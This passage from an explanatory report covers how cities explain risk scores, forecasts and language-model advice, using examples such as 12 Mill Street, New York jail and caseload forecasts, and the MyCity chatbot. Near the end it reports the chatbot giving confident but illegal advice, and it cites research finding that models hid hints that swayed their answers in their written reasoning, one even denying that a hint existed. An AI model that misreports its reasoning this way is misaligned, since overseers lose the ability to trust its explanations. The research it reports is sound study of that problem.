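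Readability doesn't guarantee a good model. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check, though readable, was poorly calibrated.

### Points scorecards

A scorecard is the easiest kind of model to read. Software picks a few yes-or-no facts and gives each a whole number of points. The official adds up the points and looks up the matching risk in a table. New York's Homebase questionnaire is a scorecard.

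Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five facts, and totals run from −1 to 4. The risks in its table follow a simple formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

A total of 1 therefore means a 50% risk, and each further point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. For 12 Mill Street, suppose the wiring violation and the heat complaints each carry one point and the 1 in the formula becomes 2. A building with neither problem has a risk of 12%, a building with one has 27%, and a building with both has 50%.

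An inspector could check this on paper. But the whole points give the two problems equal weight, and a building with only heat complaints gets an estimate of 27% instead of the original 20%. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to produce inaccurate cards. Having software search directly for the whole numbers that fit best works better, although it takes much more computation.

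### Additive models

An additive model allows finer contributions than whole points. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the values:

log-odds of a hazard = base + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + terms for pairs of inputs

The odds are the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Analysts add log-odds because any total converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

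A building with no wiring violation and no heat complaints has odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.20. The wiring violation triples the odds, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. The heat complaints multiply the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81. These contributions alone would put 12 Mill Street at 43%. Having both problems adds another 0.29, which brings the total to zero, or even odds (50%).

An explainable boosting machine learns these curves from past cases:

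1. It fits a very small decision tree to one input.
2. It moves to the next input and fits another small tree to the errors that remain.
3. It goes around all the inputs many times, changing the predictions only slightly at each step.
4. It adds up all the trees for each input, which leaves one curve per input.
5. It finds the pairs of inputs that improve the predictions most and adds a term for each.

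Managers can print the curves and look for anything odd before the tool goes live. For instance, if the predicted risk drops for buildings with no inspection on file, missing records may be coded as clean ones in the data.

Additive models also make it easy to explain a ranking, which depends on other buildings as well as this one. Suppose the owner of 12 Mill Street asks why the inspector is coming there before the house next door, which has only heat complaints. The two buildings' scores differ by 1.10 for the wiring plus 0.29 for the combination, and all the other terms cancel out.

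### Shapley attributions

If the city uses a complex model, it can divide each score among the inputs afterwards. The most common way comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. The software starts from a baseline, reveals the inputs one at a time and notes how much each one changes the estimate. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders:

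contribution of an input = average over all orders of (estimate just after revealing it − estimate just before)

In the Mill Street example, the baseline is a building with neither problem, at 0.10. There are only two orders.

| Order | Wiring violation (A) adds | Heat complaints (B) add |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| B, then A | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
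| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The contributions add up to 0.40, exactly the difference between the baseline and the score of 0.50. This partly answers Rudin's objection that explanations of a black box can't be fully faithful, because an attribution always accounts for the whole score in the case at hand. But it doesn't show how the model calculated that score. Of the 0.40, 0.15 arises only because the two problems occur together, and the method splits that amount equally between them, so an inspector who sees a separate bar for each problem on a chart can't tell that the combination raised the score.

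Selbæk and Hammer measured how much of a model such explanations convey. They turned the attributions for many cases into one curve per input, added up the curves, and checked how well the sum reproduced the model's output on new cases. Shapley attributions accounted for about 80% of the variation in that output, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around one case, accounted for 54%. Most of the remaining variation probably comes from combinations of inputs like the one at Mill Street.

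The choice of baseline can also completely change how much each factor contributes. If the city compares 12 Mill Street with a building that already has a wiring violation, the baseline is 0.25, the heat complaints contribute 0.25 and the wiring contributes nothing. In *Measuring Impact*, Nicole Jardine, chief data officer at the Cook County assessor's office, gave this as a reason Shapley attributions confuse people. She showed a table in which one home's floor area of 1,197 square feet took $49,459 off its value while the date of sale added $40,340. Neither figure makes sense to a reader who doesn't know what the home is being compared with.

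### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have moved the case across the threshold. For a loan applicant, it might be "if you had $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified".

At 12 Mill Street, removing the wiring violation lowers the score to 0.20 and removing the heat complaints lowers it to 0.25, so either change alone takes the building below the threshold of 0.30. These results are more useful to a busy inspector than the Shapley contributions because they identify the records worth checking. If the landlord has already repaired the wiring and nobody updated the file, the early inspection is no longer justified under the city's rule.

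But the explanation depends on the threshold. If the city lowered it to 0.22, removing the heat complaints would no longer be enough, and the wiring would be the only input that could change the result on its own. The explanation also depends on what counts as a small change, which Rudin argues differs from person to person. Software that counts altered inputs would treat one landlord's one-day wiring repair the same as another's rewiring of a whole building.

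### Comparable past cases

Officials often reason from earlier cases, and a tool can help by showing the ones its model treats as most similar. The Cook County Assessor's Office has published a method for doing this with LightGBM, to answer a common question from owners, "What comparable sales did you use to value my property?"

Each tree in the model puts a home through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether its living area is below a certain size. The home ends up in one of the tree's "leaves", which carries a dollar amount, and the model adds up the amounts from all the trees. To find comparable sales, the office:

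1. runs the home and all the past sales through every tree;
2. counts, for each sale, the trees in which it lands in the same leaf as the home;
3. divides by the number of trees to get a similarity score;
4. sorts the sales by that score.

The office demonstrates this on a 1,629-square-foot home built in 1997. A single tree treats a house from 1959 as its equal, a match the office admits any appraiser would probably laugh at. With ten trees, the best matches are two houses of similar size built in 1998, each of which shares six of ten leaves with the home. A house built in 2008 has a similar floor area but shares only one leaf, because the year of construction matters a lot in this model. The method gives more weight to the features the model relies on, without anyone having to set the weights.

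Every tree counts equally, whether it changes the estimate by $450 or $2,791, so some matches may depend on questions that hardly affect the price.

Jardine reports that an internal check of 113,000 comparable sales found a correlation of 0.98 with the model's estimates, and that the median comparable was 1,501 feet from the home. This is good evidence that the sales reflect how the model works, but not that the estimate is right. If the model has no data on a house's crumbling foundation, it will match that house with houses in good condition, and the comparables will still seem to support the estimate.

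In September 2025, the Cook County Assessor's Office turned the method into a public web page, the *Home Value Report*, which shows owners the five most significant sales and the data the model has on their home. The model's code was already public, but reading it took sophisticated knowledge of programming and data science, according to the office's *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025). The page also warns that analysts may have changed the value after the model produced it, and that the office does not use this tool to review appeals.

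For 12 Mill Street, the screen could show the 20 most similar buildings that crews inspected last year and what they found. An inspector may remember some of them, and she can judge whether they resemble 12 Mill Street. She should see all 20, including those where the crew found nothing, because a few alarming examples would make almost any score look justified.

Some newer models make predictions directly from past cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one in which each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the model it was built from. An official could inspect the weights to see how much each past case counted, but it would still be hard to understand how the model calculates which cases are similar.

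### When inputs overlap

Suppose two departments both record the wiring violation at 12 Mill Street, and the model raises the risk if either record is present. The building hasn't changed and its score is still 0.50. But the Shapley calculation now has three inputs, and it gives 0.10 to each wiring record and 0.20 to the heat complaints. The heat complaints, which used to be the smaller reason, are now at the top of the list.

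An inspector might notice that two of the reasons describe the same fact. The better remedy is for analysts to group overlapping records before they calculate anything, which restores the original 0.225 and 0.175. Additive models can also have this problem, because training can give the weight to either record or split it between them.

When inputs are correlated, an explanation can also depend on how the software treats an unknown input. Some software fills in a value from a reference building or from other buildings, regardless of the building's known inputs. Other software uses only values that are plausible given those inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent. If old buildings tend to have bad wiring, for example, the second approach can attribute part of a building's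 score to its age even when the model doesn't use age. Officials should therefore ask which approach their software uses before concluding that a model relies on an input.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods can give different reasons for the same score. LIME creates altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. If it gives nearly all the weight to copies that differ in only one input, it will assign about 0.30 to the wiring at 12 Mill Street and 0.25 to the heat complaints. Each number is how much the score would drop if only that problem were removed. Together they add up to 0.55, more than the whole score, so an inspector who reads them as shares of the risk will be confused.

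Explanation methods can also rank the same inputs differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared LIME and Shapley attributions for a credit model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input ranked eleventh under Shapley.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. They then showed such explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

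Sarpong and Commey argue that when methods with different assumptions disagree, the disagreement comes from those assumptions and reveals little about the model. That seems right for the Mill Street figures, which are both correct answers to different questions. A city should therefore choose one method in advance, write down the question it answers, and use that method consistently. Otherwise somebody can pick whichever explanation looks best in a given case.

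Two models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models of different types on 24 datasets, using only cases where they gave the same yes-or-no answer. Their rankings of the reasons differed substantially in 35.4% of the comparisons. Some of this disagreement may be less troubling because two models can both predict yes while one puts the risk at 51% and the other at 95%. But the problem affects readable models as well as black boxes. A scorecard shows exactly how its total was calculated, but an equally accurate scorecard might have given the inspector a different reason.

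### When somebody shapes the explanation

The duplicate wiring record also shows how a vendor could make an awkward input look unimportant. If a tool relies heavily on neighborhood, the vendor could split that information across several columns. Each column would then make only a small contribution, and none might reach the top of the list.

Ordinary data preparation can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) found that the way analysts group ages or encode race changes the Shapley attributions, and that someone could use this to hide discrimination. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a model fixed and grouped one input, age, in several ways. In 45% to 94% of cases, the attributions changed a lot while the predicted result stayed the same. But the ranking of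 the inputs barely changed, so the order of the reasons may be more reliable than the size of each one.

An official can test an explanation if the screen lets her change an input and see the new score. If the same fact is recorded more than once, she has to change all of its records together. At 12 Mill Street, deleting only one of the two records of the wiring violation would leave the score at 0.50 and make the violation look irrelevant. A small contribution from race or neighborhood to a score should never count as proof that a tool is fair. To judge fairness, managers need the error rates for each group.

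### When readers take reasons for causes

"Heat complaints added 0.175" describes the model's calculation, but an official could easily read it to mean that the lack of heat made the building that much more dangerous. Sarpong and Commey treat this confusion as a major source of misinterpretation, because most attribution methods measure associations in past data and cannot predict what would happen if someone intervened.

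If the landlord persuaded the tenants to withdraw their complaints, the score would fall to 0.25, though the apartments would be as cold as before. Installing a new boiler instead would not change the score, because last winter's complaints would stay on file.

Before acting on a reason, an official can ask whether changing that fact alone would make the building safer. Repairing the wiring probably would, but closing the complaint would not.

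### What one screen should show

An inspector has a minute or two to look at a score before deciding what to do with it. One screen could show everything she needs to make that decision for 12 Mill Street.

| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Score in words | "Inspectors would find a serious fire hazard in about half of buildings like this one. The city average is about one in eight." |
| Place in the queue | "41st of 6,200 buildings. Crews will reach about 300 this month." |
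| Calibration | "Last year crews inspected 400 buildings with scores near 50% and found a serious hazard in 188 (47%)." |
| Main contributions | "Open wiring violation and heat complaints, compared with a building that has neither. The combination raises the risk further." |
| What would change the result | "If the wiring has been repaired, the score is 20%, below the threshold of 30%." |
| Missing or stale data | "The violation is 14 months old, with no follow-up visit on file." |
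| Not in the data | "Conditions inside apartments, electric heaters in use, blocked exits." |

A score should be no more precise than the model's accuracy supports. Cook County rounds its home values, typically to the nearest $1,000, to make clear that they are estimates. For the same reason, a risk of 49.7% is better given as "about half". The calibration figure needs to come from recent cases with scores close to the one being explained, because a model can be accurate on average and badly wrong among its highest scores, which are the ones inspectors act on.

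The list of what is missing from the data is the easiest to leave out, because no software generates it automatically. Cook County publishes such a list for its valuation model. The model has no data on kitchens and other interior features, because staff can only see homes from the outside. It also doesn't use the property's condition, because more than 98% of homes in the records have the same condition rating. An official who reads this knows where her own observations add information. An inspector at Mill Street who smells burning in the stairwell has evidence that the model did not have, and the screen should make clear that the score doesn't account for it.

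## Explaining a forecast and its uncertainty

An inspector at 12 Mill Street finds out the same day whether the hazard was there, but a manager assigning caseworkers for next March has to act months before anyone can check the forecast. The forecast will almost certainly be off, so the manager needs to know how large the error tends to be.

New York's child welfare agency has used a caseload forecast since July 2024. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, the agency estimates the number of open investigations for each week of the next 12 months, citywide and by borough, and uses the results quarterly. Managers combine the forecasts with team sizes and past attrition to decide which field offices get newly trained social workers. For the underlying data, the agency counts all open investigations every Monday and treats that count as the week's average. Analysts trained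 the current version on counts from July 2021 to December 2024 and tested it on counts from January to November 2025.

The city's entry describes a model that can "accurately project future caseloads", but it gives no error figure, no range and no comparison with a simpler method. A reader can't tell whether the forecast typically misses by 3% or 30%, or whether it is too low in the Bronx every spring, and a council member can't judge how many spare caseworkers the city should pay for. The analysts who tested the model presumably have these numbers, so publishing them would take little work.

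### Trend, season and a simple rival

A forecast of this kind separates past counts into patterns that analysts can extend into the future. The trend is the slow rise or fall over months and years. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats each year. Reports of suspected abuse, for instance, may fall in August because teachers, who can report it during term, see few pupils then.

In a hypothetical borough, the underlying level is 372 open investigations in December and rises by 3 a month. If the March count is usually 5% above the underlying level, the March forecast is (372 + 9) × 1.05, or about 400.

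The agency's training data cover three and a half years, which is a short time for learning a yearly pattern. They include only three springs, so one unusual spring makes up a third of the evidence about that season.

Officials should ask how well a much simpler method would have done. For seasonal data, the usual choice is a naive baseline that repeats the count from the same week a year earlier. If the model misses by 32 cases on average and last year's count misses by 40, the model has cut the error by a fifth. If last year's count misses by only 30, the agency could use that count instead of the model.

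### Testing on later data

A flexible model can reproduce the years it learned from almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Analysts should therefore train the model on data up to some date and test it on what came afterwards. Holding back random weeks for the test isn't enough, because the number of open investigations on March 10 is easy to guess from the numbers on March 3 and March 17, when many of the same investigations are open.

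The child welfare agency did this for its caseload forecast. It used an easier test for its ranking of investigations by risk of severe harm, checking the ranking on a fifth of the cases from the same years as the training data.

The caseload test covers only 11 months, so it provides no evidence about the twelfth month of a 12-month forecast. If analysts ran it from only one starting date, the results may also be unrepresentative, because 2025 may have been an unusually easy or hard year to forecast. The New York City Department of Correction's *Jail Population Forecast Terms and Conditions Report* (2025) describes back-testing, which repeats this kind of test from a series of past dates. For each date, the jail system's analysts train the models only on earlier data, forecast the following two years and record the errors.

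A common way to sum up the errors is the mean absolute percentage error, which New York City Council's *Economic and Tax Revenue Forecast* (2026) uses to compare forecasts of tax revenue:

error = average of |actual − forecast| / actual

The vertical bars remove the sign of each error, so the result doesn't show whether a forecast is consistently too high or too low. A forecast that is 8% too low every week gets the same result as one that is 8% too low half the time and 8% too high the other half, but only the first leaves a field office short of staff every week. Officials should therefore also ask for the average error with its sign.

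They should also ask for separate error figures depending on how far ahead the forecast looks. *Water Demand Projection Accuracy and Conservation Trends in California Cities* (2025) compares the plans of 61 water suppliers with what their customers later used. On average, the suppliers overestimated demand by 18% five years ahead and 41% twenty years ahead. For a forecast of how many caseworkers are needed, the relevant distance is the time it takes to recruit and train one.

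### Prediction intervals and how to check them

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. If the forecast errors in the invented borough follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the forecast of 400, from about 334 to 466. Real errors are often lopsided, so the jail system's analysts build their intervals from the errors in their back-tests.

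Anyone who keeps the old forecasts can check the intervals against the later counts, much as one checks the calibration of a risk score. Over 40 weeks, a 90% interval should contain the actual count in about 36. If it contains the count in only 28, something may well be wrong. If the weeks were independent, a sound 90% interval would contain the count in 28 or fewer weeks in less than one of every 2,000 such 40-week periods.

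But successive weeks are correlated, because many investigations that are open one Monday are still open the next. A single surge can therefore keep the count above the range for two months. If 40 weeks contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, a sound range would miss in 30% or more of the weeks about 7% of the time. A result of 28 hits in 40 weeks is a warning, and the next step is to check when the 12 misses happened. Consecutive misses suggest a single shock, while misses scattered across the year suggest that the range is too narrow.

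### From a forecast to a staffing level

The manager in the invented borough has a forecast of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, and must decide how many cases to staff for. Staffing for 400 would leave the office short about half the time. Suppose she judges that being short by one case does three times as much harm as having room for one case too many, because an overloaded caseworker may visit a child too late, while spare capacity costs part of a salary.

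Consider adding room for one more case. If the count turns out to be above the current capacity, the extra room avoids a cost of 3. Otherwise it wastes 1. Adding room is worthwhile as long as

3 × probability of exceeding capacity > 1 × probability of staying within it

The two sides are equal when the probability of staying within capacity is three quarters. In general:

percentile to staff for = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

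The 75th percentile of this forecast is 400 + 0.674 × 40, or about 427 cases. At ten cases per worker, that means 43 caseworkers instead of 40. With these costs, staffing for 427 cases instead of 400 reduces the average cost of being wrong by about a fifth.

| Cost of a shortage relative to a surplus | Percentile | Staff for, if the standard deviation is 40 | Staff for, if it is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
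| Equal | 50th | 400 | 400 |
| 3 times | 75th | 427 | 454 |
| 9 times | 90th | 451 | 503 |
| 19 times | 95th | 466 | 532 |

Analysts can estimate the standard deviation from past errors, but the cost ratio is a judgement about children, workers and public money, over which they have no special authority. Managers should make that judgement, and the council should be able to question it when it votes on the budget. Someone who thinks a shortage is nine times as bad can move down a row without disputing the forecast. People outside the agency can't know which column to read, though, unless the agency publishes its error figure.

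Analysts can also train and test a model directly on the percentile that the manager needs. They do this with quantile loss, also called pinball loss. If y is the actual count, q the forecast and τ the chosen percentile written as a fraction:

loss = τ × (y − q) when y is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q

At τ = 0.75, a forecast of 427 has a loss of 0.75 × 23, or 17.25, if the actual count is 450, and 0.25 × 27, or 6.75, if the actual count is 400. Each case of shortage counts three times as much as a case of surplus, as in the staffing problem, and over many weeks the true 75th percentile gives the lowest average loss. Analysts can use the same formula to score the two ends of a 90% interval, at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95. This scoring penalizes a uselessly wide range, such as 0 to 5,000, which would pass any check of how often the count fell inside it.

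Letting caseworkers move between boroughs can reduce the spare capacity a city needs. Five boroughs like this one, each staffing separately, would keep room for 135 extra cases in total. If the boroughs' forecast errors were independent, a shared team could provide the same protection citywide with room for only about 60. If a surge hit the whole city, the team would need room for closer to 135.

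### The errors in one city's budget forecast

The Seattle Office of Economic and Revenue Forecasts' *2025 Q4/Year-end Revenue Report* (2026) compares the October 2025 forecast for the year with the revenue the city received, a kind of record that the caseload forecast lacks.

| Revenue in 2025 | October forecast ($ million) | Actual ($ million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund, total | 1,972.9 | 1,946.1 | −1.36% |
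| General Fund without grants and transfers | 1,628.1 | 1,635.2 | +0.43% |
| Sales and use tax | 344.4 | 348.2 | +1.09% |
| Telephone tax | 11.3 | 13.9 | +22.76% |
| Grants | 63.1 | 30.4 | −51.80% |
| Payroll expense tax (separate fund) | 385.4 | 405.9 | +5.30% |

By October the city has usually collected about 52% of the year's General Fund revenue. Measured against only the revenue still to come, the 0.43% error was closer to 0.9%, which is still good.

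The large error on grants comes mostly from how departments record them. They generally enter the full amount in the year they win a grant, then spend it and claim the money back over several years. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that the city had overestimated its income, even though its taxes and fees together came in slightly above the forecast.

Errors on small items partly cancel out in the total, as the telephone tax shows, and so do errors for small areas. If cases arrive at random, a count that averages 400 will vary by about 20, or 5%, even when analysts know the true average, while a count that averages 25 will vary by about 5, or 20%. A forecast for one field office therefore needs a much wider range, in percentage terms, than a forecast for the whole city.

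New sources of revenue are even harder to forecast because analysts have no past receipts to learn from. Seattle first imposed its payroll tax in 2021, and receipts for that year were 48.6% above the forecast made in November 2021. Receipts for 2022 were 4.8% below forecast. About 70% of the money comes from ten companies, so layoffs or share price changes at a few of them can change the total. Axios (2026) reported that the city's latest baseline forecast lowered expected payroll tax revenue by more than $50 million over three years.

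### Caution hidden in a forecast

A shortfall is also worse for budget officials than a surplus, because it forces them to make cuts in the middle of the year. They can guard against one by making an honest revenue forecast and planning to spend less than that amount, or by lowering the forecast itself.

New York City seems to have deliberately lowered its revenue forecasts for years. In *Low Expectations*, Perry (2023) compared the city's financial plans for fiscal years 2013 to 2022 with its actual revenue. The plans underestimated revenue by an average of 4.8% for the year after the current one and by 5.6% for the year after that. No plan overestimated revenue for any future year. Spending estimates did not err consistently in one direction, so Perry concludes that the caution on revenue was deliberate. Perry wrote for the Fiscal Policy Institute, a think tank that was arguing against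 budget cuts, but an error in the same direction in every plan is hard to explain by chance.

Perry considers cautious forecasts sound practice and objects only to treating the resulting budget gaps as a reason for cuts. But if the caution is hidden, a council member who sees a gap can't tell how much of it comes from the economy and how much from a safety margin that officials have already built in, and she may add a second margin of her own. Readers also can't rely on the margin staying the same. In 2026 the New York City Comptroller warned that the mayor's higher revenue projections might reverse the budget office's cautious approach.

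Comparing forecasts with one another doesn't reveal a bias they all share. The New York City Council compared its revenue forecasts with those of the mayor's budget office, the comptroller and the Independent Budget Office. The Council's had usually been closest to the actual revenue, but all four bodies tended to forecast too low, and their forecasts differed less from one another than from the actual revenue.

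Seattle makes the choice more openly, so residents can see who made it. Its forecasters prepare baseline, pessimistic and optimistic scenarios, and a council of four officials decides which to adopt. The officials chose the pessimistic scenario in April 2025 and switched to the baseline in August. Barnett (2025) reports in *New Forecast Reduces City's Projected Revenue Shortfall to $150 Million* that the switch largely explained why the projected two-year shortfall fell from around $240 million to about $150 million.

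A scenario without a probability is hard to plan with because "pessimistic" could mean one year in four or one in twenty. The New York City Comptroller was more helpful in 2026, giving a 50% chance that the economy would keep growing at the same pace or faster.

### Shocks and policy changes

In January 2025 the jail system's analysts forecast that the number of people in custody would peak at around 6,700 in February and fall to about 5,800 by the end of 2026. That February, officers in New York State's prisons went on strike, and the state stopped accepting people sentenced to state prison, who stayed in the city's jails. By the end of June the jails held 7,650 people. *Challenges in jail population and staffing levels* (citymeetings.nyc, 2025) records testimony from that May in which the department that runs the jails described the increase as unexpected. Meanwhile its uniformed staff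 had fallen from over 6,200 to about 5,900.

No model could have predicted the strike from past data, but this one also had a flaw that kept it from adjusting once the strike began. It estimated how long people stay in jail using only those who had already left, so its data did not include people still waiting for transfer. People who became ready for transfer in March 2025 waited 102 days on average, compared with 12 days in 2024. In its July report, the New York City Department of Correction switched to a method that also uses data on people still in custody.

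The new forecast was about 8,786 people by July 2027. It was based on the main patterns continuing and did not include policy changes. But the same document included an update from the mayor's criminal justice office, which described a plan to move 110 people to state prisons in one week, 225 the next and then 135 a week until the backlog of 1,036 was gone. At those rates, this would take about two months if nobody else joined the backlog. An official who read both parts had good reason to expect a lower number than the model's, at least for the following months.

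The count did fall, and the New York City Board of Correction's *Borough-Based Jail Report* (2026) gives an average daily population of 6,747 in its account of January to May 2026. For the spring of 2026, a straight line through the January 2025 forecast gives about 6,200 people, and one through the July forecast gives about 8,100. Assuming that the count would stay at its December 2024 level of 6,507 would have been more accurate than either. This is only one comparison, and the same assumption failed badly in June 2025, but it shows why forecasters should publish a naive baseline like this one next to their own numbers.

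Slow changes can make forecasts as inaccurate as sudden ones can. The California water suppliers mostly assumed that water use per person would hold steady or rise. Instead it fell by 2% a year, which adds up to a third over 20 years. Abraham, Diringer and Cooley (2020) warn in *An Assessment of Urban Water Demand Forecasts in California* that such overestimates can lead suppliers to build unneeded infrastructure.

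The child welfare agency's caseload forecast could mislead in a similar way if it counts only investigations. The agency handles a growing share of child protection cases through a separate track called CARES (Collaborative Assessment, Response, Engagement & Support), so the forecast could show a falling workload while just as many families need a caseworker. The agency has already updated its severe-harm model to include CARES cases.

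### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose the forecast for the Bronx is high and managers respond by sending more caseworkers. The extra staff close investigations sooner, and the Monday count ends up below the forecast. An auditor would record an error even though the forecast had been useful. A low forecast can leave an office short of staff, so investigations stay open longer and the next version of the model is trained on the inflated counts. Analysts can partly separate the effect of staffing from forecast error by forecasting new cases separately from the time it takes to close them, and by recording how many staff each office had.

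A forecast can also shape a decision that lasts for decades. Vital City's *What Jail Population Projections Tell You About a Government's Aspirations* argues that the most cautious projection of the jail population leads to the largest and most expensive building program. Courts and city officials can influence how many people are in jail, so assuming no change is partly a decision not to try to change that number. The City (2024), a local news site, quoted a similar objection from a member of the commission that drew up the plan to close the Rikers Island jails, who questioned why the agency with the "biggest self interest" in having as many beds as possible was leading the projections.

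His concern is reasonable, but optimistic forecasts can be wrong too. In 2019, as Sperling reported in *City reduces 2026 detainee population estimate ahead of Council’s jail vote*, the city lowered its estimate for 2026 to 3,300 detainees shortly before the City Council voted on four new jails. The actual number in 2026 was about twice that. The estimate assumed that reforms would work as officials hoped, so it was partly a goal.

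### Presenting a range to a council

In December 2022 the jail commissioner, Louis Molina, told the City Council that internal forecasts suggested the population "could be over 7,000" in 2024. Vital City's *New York City's New Jail Population Math* reports on the document behind this statement, obtained through a freedom of information request. In its cover note, the department called it an initial model that staff had since revised several times. At the end of 2024 the jails held 6,507 people. "Could be" was a fair hedge, but council members had no range or error record, and no way to know that the figure came from an initial model.

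The published jail forecasts include prediction intervals only in charts. The summaries give a single number, and people will repeat that number at a hearing.

Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that showing people the range often helps them, though officials may leave it out for fear of causing confusion. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw the uncertainty as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice combined with the uncertainty worked best.

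Wording and charts still affect how people understand a forecast. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked people in five cities what that phrase means. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, but forecasters mean that it rains on about three in ten such days. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, found that some people who saw a temperature range in a chart mistook its ends for the day's high and low. A council member could similarly misread "334 to 466" as the quietest and busiest weeks of the year. None of these experiments involved city officials making staffing decisions, so a city should test its own wording with the people who will use it.

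For the invented borough, a manager could tell the council:

"We expect about 400 open investigations in the first week of March. In nine out of ten forecasts like this one, the actual number should fall between about 330 and 470. In past tests we missed by 8% on average, and we would have missed by 10% using the previous year's count. We want to staff for 427 because we think a shortage does three times as much harm as a surplus. The forecast assumes we keep investigating the same kinds of reports, and we will redo it if that changes."

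## Explaining advice written by a language model

Advice from a language model is usually harder to check than a caseload forecast, which a manager can later compare with the actual count. The advice mixes facts, estimates and opinions, and it reads equally well whether or not the facts are right. It can also change when somebody rewords the question. The reasons a model gives for its advice may not be the ones that produced it.

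### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters tested it the following spring. THE CITY (2024) reported that, according to the chatbot, businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal, and the third is legal only in rare circumstances. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot got the minimum wage wrong. The wrong answers sounded as confident as the correct ones, so a shop owner could not have told them apart by tone.

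The city kept the chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The city improved some answers and added a warning not to use them as legal or professional advice, even though the chatbot's purpose was to explain legal rules.

More than a year later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) showed that the chatbot's answers still varied with small changes in wording, and even when the same question was repeated. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. A question about summer programs "for kid 5 year old" failed, while the same question about a "5 year old kid" worked. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors noted that this could particularly affect people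 with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors found that the office had left some questions out of its accuracy calculation. With every question counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

The two sides also calculated negative feedback differently. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Fifty of them chose "thumbs down", which is 71% of those who clicked but only about 2.3% of all questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because people who click may be unusually annoyed, and a shop owner who is wrongly told he can refuse cash may be satisfied with the answer. To measure accuracy, the city needed staff who know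 the rules to grade a random sample of answers.

In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can give different results. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

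One way to test a model's explanation is to add a hint to the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that the question contained no hint, even though the hint had affected its answer. In city government, the hint might be a line in the request that mentions which option the mayor prefers.

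Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a model's reasons help anyone predict what it will do next. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly short descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers. The test had four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about one case and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees the answer, but not the explanation, and predicts what the first model will answer in the similar case.
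3. The second model predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 possible points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A model's stated reasons therefore contain information about how it reaches its answers.

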